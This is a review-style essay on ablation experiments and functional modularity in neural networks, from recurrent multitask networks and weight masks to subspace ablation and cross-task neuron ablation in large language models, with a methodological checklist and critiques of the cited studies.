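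Suppose an ablation makes a model write "the keys is". The ablated part might have detected that "keys" is plural, carried that information to the verb's position, or chosen the verb's form. Losing any of these functions would cause the same error, but the effects at intermediate points should differ. If the part detects plurals, supplying the plural signal further along should restore the correct verb. If it chooses the verb's form, the signal should already be present, so supplying it again should not help.

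Hu and colleagues illustrate organisation with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain show preparatory activity. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might back each other up, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The two sides are therefore partly redundant modules that can each restore the other, an arrangement that no single lesion would have revealed.

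A double dissociation is mainly evidence of causal relevance, which is enough for separability. Functional modularity in the strong sense is also a claim about the parts' roles and organisation. To support it, a researcher has to predict what each part does to intermediate activity, then disturb parts together or cut the connections between them.

Hu and colleagues offer a framework for reasoning, not a new experiment, and they don't expect any one study to answer every question. Two of their other principles apply to ablation. One is that researchers should treat the choice of neurons, subspaces or layers as a hypothesis to test. The other is that they should ask how far a finding depends on how they measured it.

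### A checklist for ablation studies

1. The intact network performs every task well, and the tasks are similarly robust to general disturbance.
2. The researchers test the selected parts on tasks that played no role in finding them, including tasks with different wording and layout.
3. At least one contrast or replacement is broad enough to reveal machinery that near-identical inputs share.
4. The pattern survives more than one kind of replacement.
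5. Random ablations, matched for size, layer and typical output, don't reproduce it.
6. The results cover a range of severities and include the losses on "spared" tasks.
7. The statistics account for every pair of tasks tested and every set of parts searched.
8. Joint ablations or measurements of later layers check for self-repair.
9. Claims about networks in general rest on several separately trained networks.
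10. Claims of functional modularity include evidence about what each part computes and how the parts interact.

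## Networks trained on several known tasks

Researchers who ablate a language model can only guess which of its tasks should share machinery. The guess is easier when researchers design the tasks and train the network on them. For example, a task and the same task with an added delay should overlap, while two tasks with no step in common could use separate modules. The researchers still have to find out how the network solves the tasks, but they can compare the pattern of damage with what each task requires. Early experiments of this kind ablated units, and later ones ablated individual weights and then subspaces. Some networks that looked mixed at one of these levels showed dissociations between tasks at another.

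### Clusters of units

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks like those that neuroscientists give to monkeys. The units in such a network pass their outputs to one another at every time step, so the network can respond to a stimulus after it disappears. The Go task required a response in the direction of a stimulus, and the Anti task required a response in the opposite direction. In a decision-making task called DM1, the network had to report the direction of the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli. Other tasks added a delay or a second set of stimuli to ignore. A separate input indicated which task to perform.

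To find out which units took part in which tasks, the team measured how much each unit's activity varied from one stimulus to another. A unit that gives the same output whatever the stimulus carries no information about it. For a pair of tasks A and B, the comparison is the fractional task variance, which Saha and colleagues also use:

FTV = (variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

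A unit with a variance of 0.09 in Anti and 0.01 in DM1 scores 0.8, so it is mainly an Anti unit. A unit that varies equally in both tasks scores zero.

In networks of the team's standard design, the units formed about 15 clusters, each active in a particular group of tasks. The team ablated each cluster by cutting its outgoing connections. Losing one cluster mainly harmed performance on the Anti tasks, and losing another mainly harmed decisions about stimuli in one of the network's two input channels.

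Two of the decision tasks presented stimuli in both channels. One required the network to judge channel 1 and ignore channel 2, and the other required the reverse. In one network that the team examined closely, most units fell into three groups. Ablating group 1 abolished performance on the first task but left the other decision tasks intact, and ablating group 2 did the same for the second task. Ablating group 3 impaired every decision task. Groups 1 and 2 selected the relevant channel, and both fed into group 3, which made the decision.

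Someone who had tried only the first two ablations would have seen a clean double dissociation and might have inferred a separate decision system for each channel. The third ablation revealed the part that the channels share. This arrangement is close to the one Chater imagined, in which two mechanisms overlap except for one component each.

Networks trained on the same tasks did not always develop specialised clusters. The team trained 256 networks with different settings, and the most important was the activation function, the fixed function that turns a unit's total input into its output. Over 80% of the networks whose units had no upper limit on their output developed more than five clusters. About 80% of those whose units' output levelled off at a maximum had only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed. Networks that learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protected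 earlier learning, had more mixed units, which looked more like neurons recorded in monkeys.

### Shared patterns of activity

Yang's team showed that the clusters behaved like modules but did not establish why. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for the reason in how a network's activity changes over time. They searched for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. For tasks that required remembering a direction, the networks had a ring of fixed points, each representing a direction. The activity settled near the point for the remembered direction and stayed there through the delay.

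Several memory tasks used the same ring. Tasks that only required remembering which of two categories a stimulus belonged to shared a different structure, with two stable points. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable structures dynamical motifs. The sharing also occurred in networks almost ten times as large, so a shortage of units does not seem to explain it.

Driscoll and colleagues then ablated clusters of units in networks trained on 15 tasks. Ablating one cluster harmed performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In the intact network, the ring of fixed points rotates when it is time to respond, so that the output connections can read the remembered direction. The ablation badly distorted the fixed points of the response period but left those of the stimulus period largely unchanged. These changes are evidence about the cluster's role that accuracy scores alone would not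 have provided. The division into clusters is less certain, because Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for separating them is arbitrary.

Their account also explains why the activation function matters so much. Two computations that might interfere with each other work best in orthogonal subspaces, which are sets of directions at right angles to each other. Two patterns of activity are at right angles if multiplying them unit by unit and adding the results gives zero. If no output can be negative, that sum is zero only when no unit is active in both patterns, so the computations have to use different units. If outputs can be negative, two patterns can be at right angles while using the same units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Networks with the activation function tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, had much the same groupings of tasks as the other networks, but the groupings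 did not line up with individual units.

Later studies added variations on cluster ablation. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* also describes the reverse test, which keeps only one cluster active to see what it can do by itself. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* measures the share of trials that a damaged network completes separately from its accuracy on those trials, which distinguishes a network that never answers from one that answers wrongly.

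*Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* describes a network trained to recognise human activities with a penalty on wiring. Four modules emerged, which did not happen when training was for task performance alone. Removing any one of three modules almost abolished recognition of walking. Removing either of two of these three did not harm recognition of falls and could improve it. That improvement violates an assumption of the proof about crossovers and single resources, which is that damage never helps.

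### Faces, objects and other categories

The same question arises in vision, where neuroscientists have long debated why the brain has areas that respond mainly to faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues compared networks trained to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained on only one of these tasks did poorly on the other. A network trained on both developed largely separate systems for them. Ablating the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition more than object recognition, and ablating the units that mattered most for objects did the opposite.

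Dobs and colleagues also trained networks on other visual categories to find out whether faces were a special case. These categories separated too, but to varying degrees. The result supports the view that training generally tends to produce specialised parts, even when nothing in the design favours faces. It remains unclear how much of the division comes from differences in the computations and how much from differences in the pictures.

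*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, a 2024 study, used contrastive learning, a kind of training that needs no category labels. It reports that when units with similar preferences were silenced, recognition tended to suffer more for categories that activated those units more strongly, with a correlation of −0.61. Silencing the face-selective units in the first five layers also weakened the next layer's response to faces more than its response to other categories. Response preferences were therefore a useful but incomplete guide to what the network would lose, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about 37% of the variation.

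### Masks that keep only the necessary weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that examining units can fail to reveal modules, because two computations may pass through the same unit but use different incoming and outgoing weights. In that case, the unit only carries signals for both circuits.

They freeze the weights of a trained network and give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. They then train these probabilities on a single target task. A penalty pushes all the probabilities down, so a weight tends to be kept only if the target task needs it. The resulting mask leaves some weights at their original values and sets the rest to zero. It cannot rescale a weight, because rescaling might give the network a function it did not have before.

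Deleting weights can also change what a network computes. If the network performs a task well with the mask in place, the remaining weights are sufficient for that task, but the intact network may do it some other way. Csordás and colleagues therefore invert the mask, which removes the weights it kept and restores the others. If the target task then collapses and another task survives, the removed weights were necessary for the target task but not for the other. The test works only if the two tasks use entirely different weights. If they share even a few important ones, the inverted mask can damage both tasks, which makes a small overlap hard to distinguish from a large one.

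In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the layers next to the input and output. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

A feedforward network with only its addition weights left usually added when given multiplication problems. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers instead, so Csordás and colleagues infer that addition and multiplication were more intertwined in the LSTM.

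The double-addition experiment gave the network four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and required it to output *a* + *b* in one place and *c* + *d* in another. The operation is identical and so is the range of numbers, so a single adder could do both jobs. Before any damage, the networks were right every time. These are their accuracies after inverted masks removed the weights needed for one of the sums:

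| Weights removed | Feedforward, *a* + *b* | Feedforward, *c* + *d* | LSTM, *a* + *b* | LSTM, *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Guessing would give 1%. The LSTM's double dissociation is almost perfect, although both sets of weights perform the same operation. They may use different internal methods, but the tasks don't differ in any way that requires this. As with Shallice's two patches of the visual field, the functions are separable but not different in kind. An experimenter who removed the first adder and tested only *a* + *b* would wrongly conclude that the network could no longer add.

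The networks might have learned two adders because sharing one would require them to route both pairs of numbers to the same place and then send each answer to the right output. Csordás and colleagues suggest that such routing is hard for standard networks to learn because the same weights have to move the information and transform it. Across the two experiments, sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

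That would also fit the extensive sharing that Driscoll and colleagues found, because their tasks used the same stimulus inputs and outputs. Tasks whose inputs arrive through different channels may dissociate for that reason alone, so an experimenter should try to match the channels before attributing a dissociation to different computations.

Csordás and colleagues found similar duplication in more complex networks. In SCAN, a test in which networks translate simple commands into sequences of actions, some weights served only particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed the other combinations. In image classifiers, they found weights that mattered for only one class, and removing these sharply reduced accuracy on that class.

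### Rotating and stretching the axes

The unit-level results for tanh networks could mean that they have no modules, or that their modules lie along directions that involve many units. Driscoll and colleagues had proposed the second explanation, and Saha and colleagues tested it in October 2026 by ablating subspaces.

Their method multiplies a layer's activity **h** by a matrix *Q* to get a new set of coordinates, **z** = *Q***h**. They divide the coordinates into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual block for everything else. To ablate a task's subspace, they set its block to zero and convert the result back with the inverse of *Q*. In the recurrent networks, they repeat this at every time step. They compare three kinds of matrix, each of which includes the one before:

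- **Permutation:** *Q* only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units.
- **Orthogonal:** *Q* can rotate the axes but preserves all lengths and angles.
- **Invertible:** *Q* can also stretch and skew the space, as long as the change is reversible. A limit on the condition number, which is the ratio of the greatest stretch to the smallest, rules out extreme distortions.

In the earlier example, one task depended on the sum of two units and the other on their difference. A rotation was enough to separate them because those directions are at right angles. Now suppose that the units output 3 and 1, task A depends only on the first unit (3), and task B depends on the sum (4). These directions are only 45° apart, so no rotation separates them cleanly, but an invertible map can use the first unit and the sum as its two coordinates. Setting the first coordinate to zero and keeping the second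 changes the units to 0 and 4, so A loses its information and B still gets 4. Setting the second to zero and keeping the first changes the units to 3 and −3, so A still gets 3 and B loses its information.

To measure the separation, Saha and colleagues use a double dissociation index:

DDI = smaller target loss − larger collateral loss (or 0 if this is negative)

A target loss is the fall in accuracy on the task that an ablation is meant to impair, and a collateral loss is the fall on the other task. Their smaller experiment is based on a task that Valerio Mante and colleagues devised, in which a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicates which to report. Intact networks averaged 87.2% accuracy on both tasks. Ablating the motion subspace reduced average accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Ablating the colour subspace reduced it to 84.6% on motion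 and 55.8% on colour. The smaller target loss is 31.4 points and the larger collateral loss is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28.

Any score above zero implies a crossover, but scores from different tasks are hard to compare. The Mante task has two possible answers, so a network that guesses is right half the time and the index cannot go much above 0.37. A score of 0.28 on this task is about three quarters of that limit.

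The main experiment used networks trained on 11 of the tasks from Yang's work. Saha and colleagues chose Anti and DM1 as a pair with no computation in common. They compared tanh networks with softplus networks, whose outputs are always positive and have no upper limit.

| Blocks found by | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking units by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
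| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units strongly favoured one of the two tasks, and ablating units was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh networks, 30% of units did, but ablating them impaired the other task so much that the index was zero. Searching for a better way to assign the tanh units raised the index only to 0.08. The rotation revealed a clear dissociation that the unit-level analysis did not show, and the invertible map improved on it.

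This confirms that Anti and DM1 are separable in the tanh networks, but not that each task has its own machinery. In the invented system from earlier, each task drew 80% of its performance from one part and 20% from the other. Removing each part completely would give an index of 0.60, higher than the tanh networks' best score, even though both tasks use both parts. The double-addition LSTM, which has two copies of the same operation, would score 0.97.

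### Can the search create the separation?

The skewed-axes example used directions 45° apart, but the same method works for any two directions that are not identical. Suppose task B depends on the first unit plus a tenth of the second, which comes to 3.1, so that it relies on almost the same information as task A. An invertible map can still remove A and preserve B by setting the first unit to 0 and the second to 31. In a single layer with simple linear outputs, perfect separation by an unrestricted invertible map is therefore almost guaranteed and shows very little.

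The example also shows that such an "ablation" may do more than remove something. It raised the second unit from 1 to 31, probably far outside its normal range, to make up for the loss of the first. The limit on the condition number, which would be about 20 here, restricts such compensation. Recurrence in the networks also restricts it, because the altered activity feeds back at every step and has to remain usable by whatever performs the spared task.

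Another concern is how Saha and colleagues choose the map. They train it so that a simple readout from each block can produce the answers to that block's task, which does not directly reward a dissociation. But every 100 rounds of training, they also calculate an approximate dissociation score, and they keep the version that scored highest. Testing that version on new trials guards against a result that depends on particular stimuli, but the map still comes from a search that favoured dissociation. As with Plunkett and Bandelow's thousands of damaged networks, the important comparison is how often the same search produces a dissociation in a network without modules.

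Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this, including one with pairs of tasks that ought to overlap. DM1 forms part of a delayed version of the same task, and a third version adds a second channel of stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favourable subspace size and condition number, the index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. These low values also count against the possibility that the method merely finds the signal that specifies the task. Every task has its own signal, so if removing that signal were enough to separate two tasks, the overlapping pairs should have separated as well.

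For the other controls, they used ten networks trained on the Mante task:

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |

None of the random or shuffled maps matched the real map for the same network, but the random maps are a weak comparison. The index levelled off with subspaces of about 15 to 20 dimensions out of 256. A random subspace of 15 dimensions covers only about 6% of the space, so ablating it may not harm either task. Shuffling is a better control because it repeats the search and shows that the search does not turn noise into a dissociation. But it also removes anything that would lead the map to directions that matter to the tasks. A more realistic worry is that the tasks share most of their machinery and the search finds the small part that differs.

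The overlapping pairs only partly address this worry. When one task contains another, damage that impairs the smaller task should also impair the larger one, so a double dissociation would be surprising under any method. Tasks that share a central stage, although neither contains the other, are harder cases. Yang's two decision tasks, which share a third group, are an example.

The Mante networks may be a case of this kind. When Saha and colleagues ablated the residual, accuracy fell to 72.4% on motion and 72.0% on colour. They conclude that the residual holds shared or redundant information. The networks therefore contain separable parts alongside a residual that matters equally to both tasks. The index leaves out the residual because it uses only the two target blocks.

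These controls make it unlikely that the dissociations are merely artefacts of the choice of axes. The ablations impaired one task and largely spared the other, which is a fact about the network regardless of the coordinates the researchers used to find it. But more freedom to choose the axes makes separation easier, so success with an invertible map is weaker evidence of organisation than success with a rotation, which is in turn weaker evidence than success with units. In the Mante networks, only the invertible map succeeded, while units and rotations scored near zero at every subspace size.

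The researchers used the Anti and DM1 tasks to find the two subspaces, and they report the damage only for those two tasks, although the networks had learned nine others. Ablating the Anti subspace and testing the networks on the other nine as well would show whether it is specialised for reversed responses or contributes to much of what the networks do.

### Finding neighbours instead of ablating

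Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate "under subspace ablation". In their experiments on these models, they searched for subspaces in the models' internal activity and checked which inputs had similar activity in each one. They did not remove a subspace and measure how the model's behaviour changed.

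For vision, they repainted photographs in the styles of different artworks. A good content subspace should place a photograph near other versions of the same scene, and a good style subspace should place it near other scenes in the same style. With an invertible map of Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, an image's neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. Rotations gave ratios of 7.2 for style and 2.6 for content, and reordering the units gave about 1 for both, meaning no separation. In most other model families, separation also increased from reordering to rotations to invertible maps, but ResNets, a common type of image network, showed little separation with any map.

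The same appendix includes two relevant controls. When the labels for content and style were randomly shuffled, the ratios stayed close to 1. The method also failed, as it should, to separate the exact content of an image of a handwritten digit from the digit's identity, because anything that captures the exact content also reveals which digit it is.

The language models were GPT-2 XL and two smaller models called Pythia. Saha and colleagues trained the maps on sentences paired with a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning, and with a sentence that has the same grammatical structure but different words. A separate language model wrote the second kind. They then tested the maps on 627 new sentences. For syntax, their score was:

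*S* = (matches found in the syntactic subspace − matches found in the semantic subspace) / matches found in the syntactic subspace

Here a match is a sentence with the same structure. If the syntactic subspace found 40 matches and the semantic subspace found 2, the score would be 38/40 = 0.95. The score for semantics works the same way, with the subspaces exchanged and paraphrases as the matches. These are the results when only the single nearest neighbour counted:

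| Model | Map | Syntax | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 XL | Invertible | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 410M | Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Pythia 410M | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 410M | Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The syntactic result is more impressive because sentences with the same structure shared few words. Paraphrases often share words, as Saha and colleagues point out, so the "semantic" subspace may partly reflect vocabulary. The score is also relative, so it would be the same if the two subspaces found 4,000 and 200 matches.

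Good retrieval shows that a subspace contains information about syntax or meaning, but not that the model uses that subspace to write grammatical or meaningful text. In the Mante networks, for example, Saha and colleagues found single directions in the activity that predicted the motion and colour evidence, accounting for about 77% of the variation in each. When they removed any one of these directions, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

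They say the missing experiment for vision is to remove the content subspace and test whether the model stops recognising objects but still judges textures correctly. The equivalent for language would be to remove the syntactic subspace while the model is writing and count grammatical errors and errors of meaning separately.

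## Cross-task ablations in large language models

Nobody decides which abilities a large language model should acquire, so researchers have to guess how it might be divided. In 2023, Nicky Pochinkov tested one guess by deleting the neurons that seemed to matter more for computer code than for other text. This reduced the models' ability to predict code much more than their ability to predict other text.

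Later studies disagree about what such experiments reveal. Han and colleagues conclude that language models have the same broad divisions as the human brain, while Hanna and colleagues did not find a unified language system. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reports a language system in every model tested, but only patchy evidence of systems for reasoning and social understanding. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers examined different parts of the models and compared different inputs.

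### Selective damage across 46 tasks

Han and colleagues took their four domains from research on the brain, where partly separate networks support language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used 8 language tasks, 20 formal, 9 physical and 9 social. The formal tasks range from addition to predicting what a short program will print. One physical task is to judge whether objects float or sink, and one social task is to judge how a person feels after winning or losing a competition. Many of these tasks have not yet been tested with brain imaging, so assigning them to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

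The six models had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters (weights and biases) and came from four model families. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for one task, accuracy on another task fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the two belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points if they did not. These are the average losses for each domain:

| Domain | Its neurons, its other tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
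|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Performance on each domain's tasks fell most when that domain's own neurons were ablated. On average, the effects cross over, so a single resource that only declines with damage can't explain them. The pattern appeared in every model, with losses of 18.2 to 26.4 points on tasks in the ablated domain and 2.1 to 3.8 points on tasks in other domains.

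The average loss of 25.9 points within domains mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has the largest losses and, with 20 tasks, accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating other domains' neurons lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half the 7.9-point loss from ablating the neurons for another social task. Han and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the 7.9-point loss and either of the two cross-domain figures (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146). Nine tasks may be too few to detect a modest effect. Several of the social tasks also depend on a contrast between good and bad, such as winning or losing, praise or shame, and moral or immoral acts. Neurons that encode whether an event is pleasant could matter for all of these tasks without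 contributing to any reasoning about other minds.

These losses come from counterfactual replacement, which inflates them. The next table compares all three kinds of replacement in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the loss on tasks in other domains:

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
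| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The direction of the effect is the same in all twelve cells, and the social difference is significant under both mean and zero replacement. The neurons contribute selectively, but the losses are small. With mean replacement, the model lost fewer than two points on physical and social tasks, so it kept nearly all of its ability in those domains. A neuropsychologist would hardly call a patient with such a small loss impaired.

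Han and colleagues report opposite errors in ordinary writing, bad grammar after one ablation and bad physics after the other, but both examples come from a single question. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature, and ablated the top 5% of neurons to make the effects visible in one answer. In their accuracy tests on the same model, counterfactual ablations of that size lowered accuracy in other domains by an average of 16.6 points, so the clear separation in this example may not be typical.

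### Wording, ability and type of answer

Shared vocabulary might still explain some of the neuron overlap within a domain. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which handles the language tasks fairly well but fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. If vocabulary were responsible, GPT-2 should show the same divisions as the larger models, because it also represents word meanings.

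GPT-2 did show some division between domains, with 2.7 times as much neuron overlap between tasks in the same domain as between tasks in different domains. In the six large models, the ratio was 3.5 to 5.9. GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 when Han and colleagues left out the language tasks, which suggests that it mainly separated language from everything else. They conclude that the finer divisions appear only in models that can do the tasks.

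The comparison is useful, but GPT-2 differs from the other models in size as well as ability. It has only about 37,000 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% for a task is about 37 neurons, which makes its overlap figures coarse. A closer control would be an early training checkpoint of one of the large models, from before it could do the reasoning tasks.

Han and colleagues estimated how strongly two tasks being in the same domain predicts neuron overlap, after controlling for the similarity of their prompts. The standardised effect of domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three measures of similarity, but only 0.14 with SBERT, a model designed to compare the meanings of sentences. All four effects were statistically significant, so similar prompts don't account for all the overlap, but they may account for much of it.

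These measures compare the questions but not the answers. Han and colleagues calculated each neuron's attribution at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, where neurons can directly favour one answer over another. The domains tend to require different kinds of answer, such as a word form, a number, a physical property or a feeling. Some "arithmetic" neurons might therefore help the model choose between numbers in any context.

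The type of answer can't explain everything, because the formal domain also includes programs that print words and logic problems with yes-or-no answers. The automatic grouping of tasks still came close to the four domains. A direct test would be to ablate the arithmetic neurons and ask the model questions that have numerical answers but need no arithmetic, such as how many legs a spider has. If accuracy fell as much as it does on sums, the neurons would be specialised for numerical answers rather than arithmetic.

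### How many neurons related tasks share

Han and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one list. The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two lists of 1,000 neurons each, 12.9% is equivalent to about 229 shared neurons (229 of the 1,771 different neurons on the two lists), and 3.0% to about 58.

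About 77% of a task's top neurons are therefore missing from the list for a typical task in the same domain. Han and colleagues also varied the length of the lists. This table converts their averages into the approximate share of one task's neurons that also appear on another task's list:

| Neurons selected per task | Shared within a domain | Shared across domains | Expected from random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
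| 0.05% | 23% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | 25% | 19% | 5% |

The sets of neurons that Han and colleagues describe as "largely distinct" are still related. At the 0.1% cut-off, tasks in different domains share nearly 60 times as many neurons as random lists would. That comparison is lenient, because the important neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the middle and later layers, which makes overlap more likely. At the 5% cut-off, though, a task shares almost as many neurons with tasks from other domains as with tasks from its own.

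The low overlap within domains may mean that each domain is a family of different mechanisms with some neurons in common, or that the rankings are so noisy that even two versions of the same task would produce quite different lists. Hanna and colleagues provide a rough benchmark by comparing two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country that a capital belongs to. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.43, which means they shared about 60% of their connections if they were the same size. Their study measured connections rather than neurons, so the benchmark is only loosely comparable, but it suggests that perfect overlap is the wrong standard and that 23% is still low.

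The ablations reveal more dependence between tasks than comparing their lists of top neurons does. A task can share less than a quarter of its top neurons with another task and still lose over 25 points when the other task's top neurons are ablated. The shared neurons may be the most influential ones, or many neurons may just miss the cut-off for one task but still contribute to it. Ablating only the shared neurons, and then the same number of unshared ones, would help to distinguish these explanations.

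Averages over a whole domain can also hide smaller groups of tasks. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and some are close variants, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. These variants raise the domain's average overlap even if arithmetic, logic and programming have little in common. Han and colleagues report that mathematics tasks share more neurons with code tasks than with physical reasoning tasks, which supports a broader formal domain. But a domain whose tasks share a minority of their top neurons looks more like a set of loosely related mechanisms than one module that does the same job in every task.

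### Circuits for grammar and for other abilities

Hanna and colleagues tested a broader division, between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence includes getting grammar, word endings and word meanings right. Functional competence means using language for tasks that also require knowledge or reasoning. Their five formal tasks included making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. Their functional tasks included recalling capitals, choosing a year later than a given one, and tracking which box contains an object.

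They found circuits for these tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of connections between attention heads, MLP layers, and the model's input and output. The average circuit contained between 0.71% and 3.00% of a model's connections, depending on the task.

If one system handled formal competence, the circuits for formal tasks should have overlapped heavily with one another and very little with the circuits for functional tasks. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The most similar groups mixed formal and functional tasks. For example, three of the formal tasks formed a cluster, but the next task to join it was the functional task about years.

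Hanna and colleagues tested whether functional tasks overlap with formal ones only because the model has to read the questions. They gave Llama 3 8B two tasks that involve almost no language: sums in digits, and repeating a randomly chosen piece of text. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits. The connections common to every circuit, mostly between MLP layers, don't explain the overlap either. Excluding them removed at least half of each circuit but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

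These results appear to contradict Han and colleagues, who found a clear division between language and reasoning. The two studies found similar overlap among language tasks (9.9% for Han and colleagues, 15% for Hanna and colleagues), but very different overlap between language and other tasks (1.0% for Han and colleagues, 11% for Hanna and colleagues). The connections Hanna and colleagues studied are much larger units than neurons. Two tasks can use the same connection between two MLP layers but rely on different neurons inside them, so unrelated tasks will look more similar at the level of connections.

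Han and colleagues object that "functional" groups together abilities that depend on different brain networks. This is a good reason to expect little overlap among functional tasks, but it doesn't explain why the formal tasks also overlapped so little, since all of them should depend on the brain's language network.

Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well a circuit found on one task preserves the model's performance on another. A score of 1 means the circuit preserves that performance fully.

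| Circuit and test task | Median faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by these scores, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The same happened when they built circuits from whole components or individual output values. Overlap and faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends more on connections with large effects. Two circuits that share only a few connections may still share the ones with the largest effects.

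Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them. They don't claim to have found a single formal network. Their caution seems right, because even the higher cross-task scores are low. A formal circuit that preserves at least 85% of performance on its own task typically preserves only 11% on another formal task. A high score can also be misleading if it comes partly from leaving out components that work against the correct answer.

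Cross-task faithfulness measures what a model can do with only one circuit, while an ablation measures what it can do without that circuit, and neither result implies the other. For example, a formal circuit might be unable to do arithmetic on its own but still provide something the model needs for arithmetic. To establish a double dissociation, Hanna and colleagues would have to remove each circuit and test the other tasks.

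### When the language units go

For their language localiser, AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, and ranked its units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences. They then zeroed the top 1% and, for comparison, equally large random sets. These are the average scores of ten models on three collections of language tests:

| Test | Intact | Language units zeroed | Random units zeroed |
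|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym (grammar) | 80.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP (choosing the acceptable sentence) | 82.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE (broader language understanding) | 56.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

A model that guesses scores 50 on BLiMP, so the models had lost most of the ability it measures. Several also produced gibberish when continuing "The quick brown fox", while the same models with random damage wrote recognisable English.

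The units clearly matter for language, but this experiment doesn't show that they matter only for language, because AlKhamissi and colleagues did not measure mathematical or social reasoning after ablating them. In their view, a model without these units can't understand its input and therefore can't do any task given in words. But Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons lowered scores by less than half a point on tasks in other domains, including many written in sentences.

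The two results are compatible because the researchers isolated different things and called both of them language. Comparing sentences with non-words identifies units involved in almost anything that depends on real text, including recognising words and combining their meanings. Comparing "The keys on the table" with "The key on the table" holds most of that processing constant and mainly identifies neurons that help choose between "are" and "is", so a model could lose those neurons and still understand a question about rubber bands.

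Han and colleagues widen the gap by scoring neurons only at the last position. This excludes any neuron that helps the model understand the third word of a question but has no effect at the end of the prompt. Their language neurons are therefore closer to a system for finishing sentences correctly than to one for reading them.

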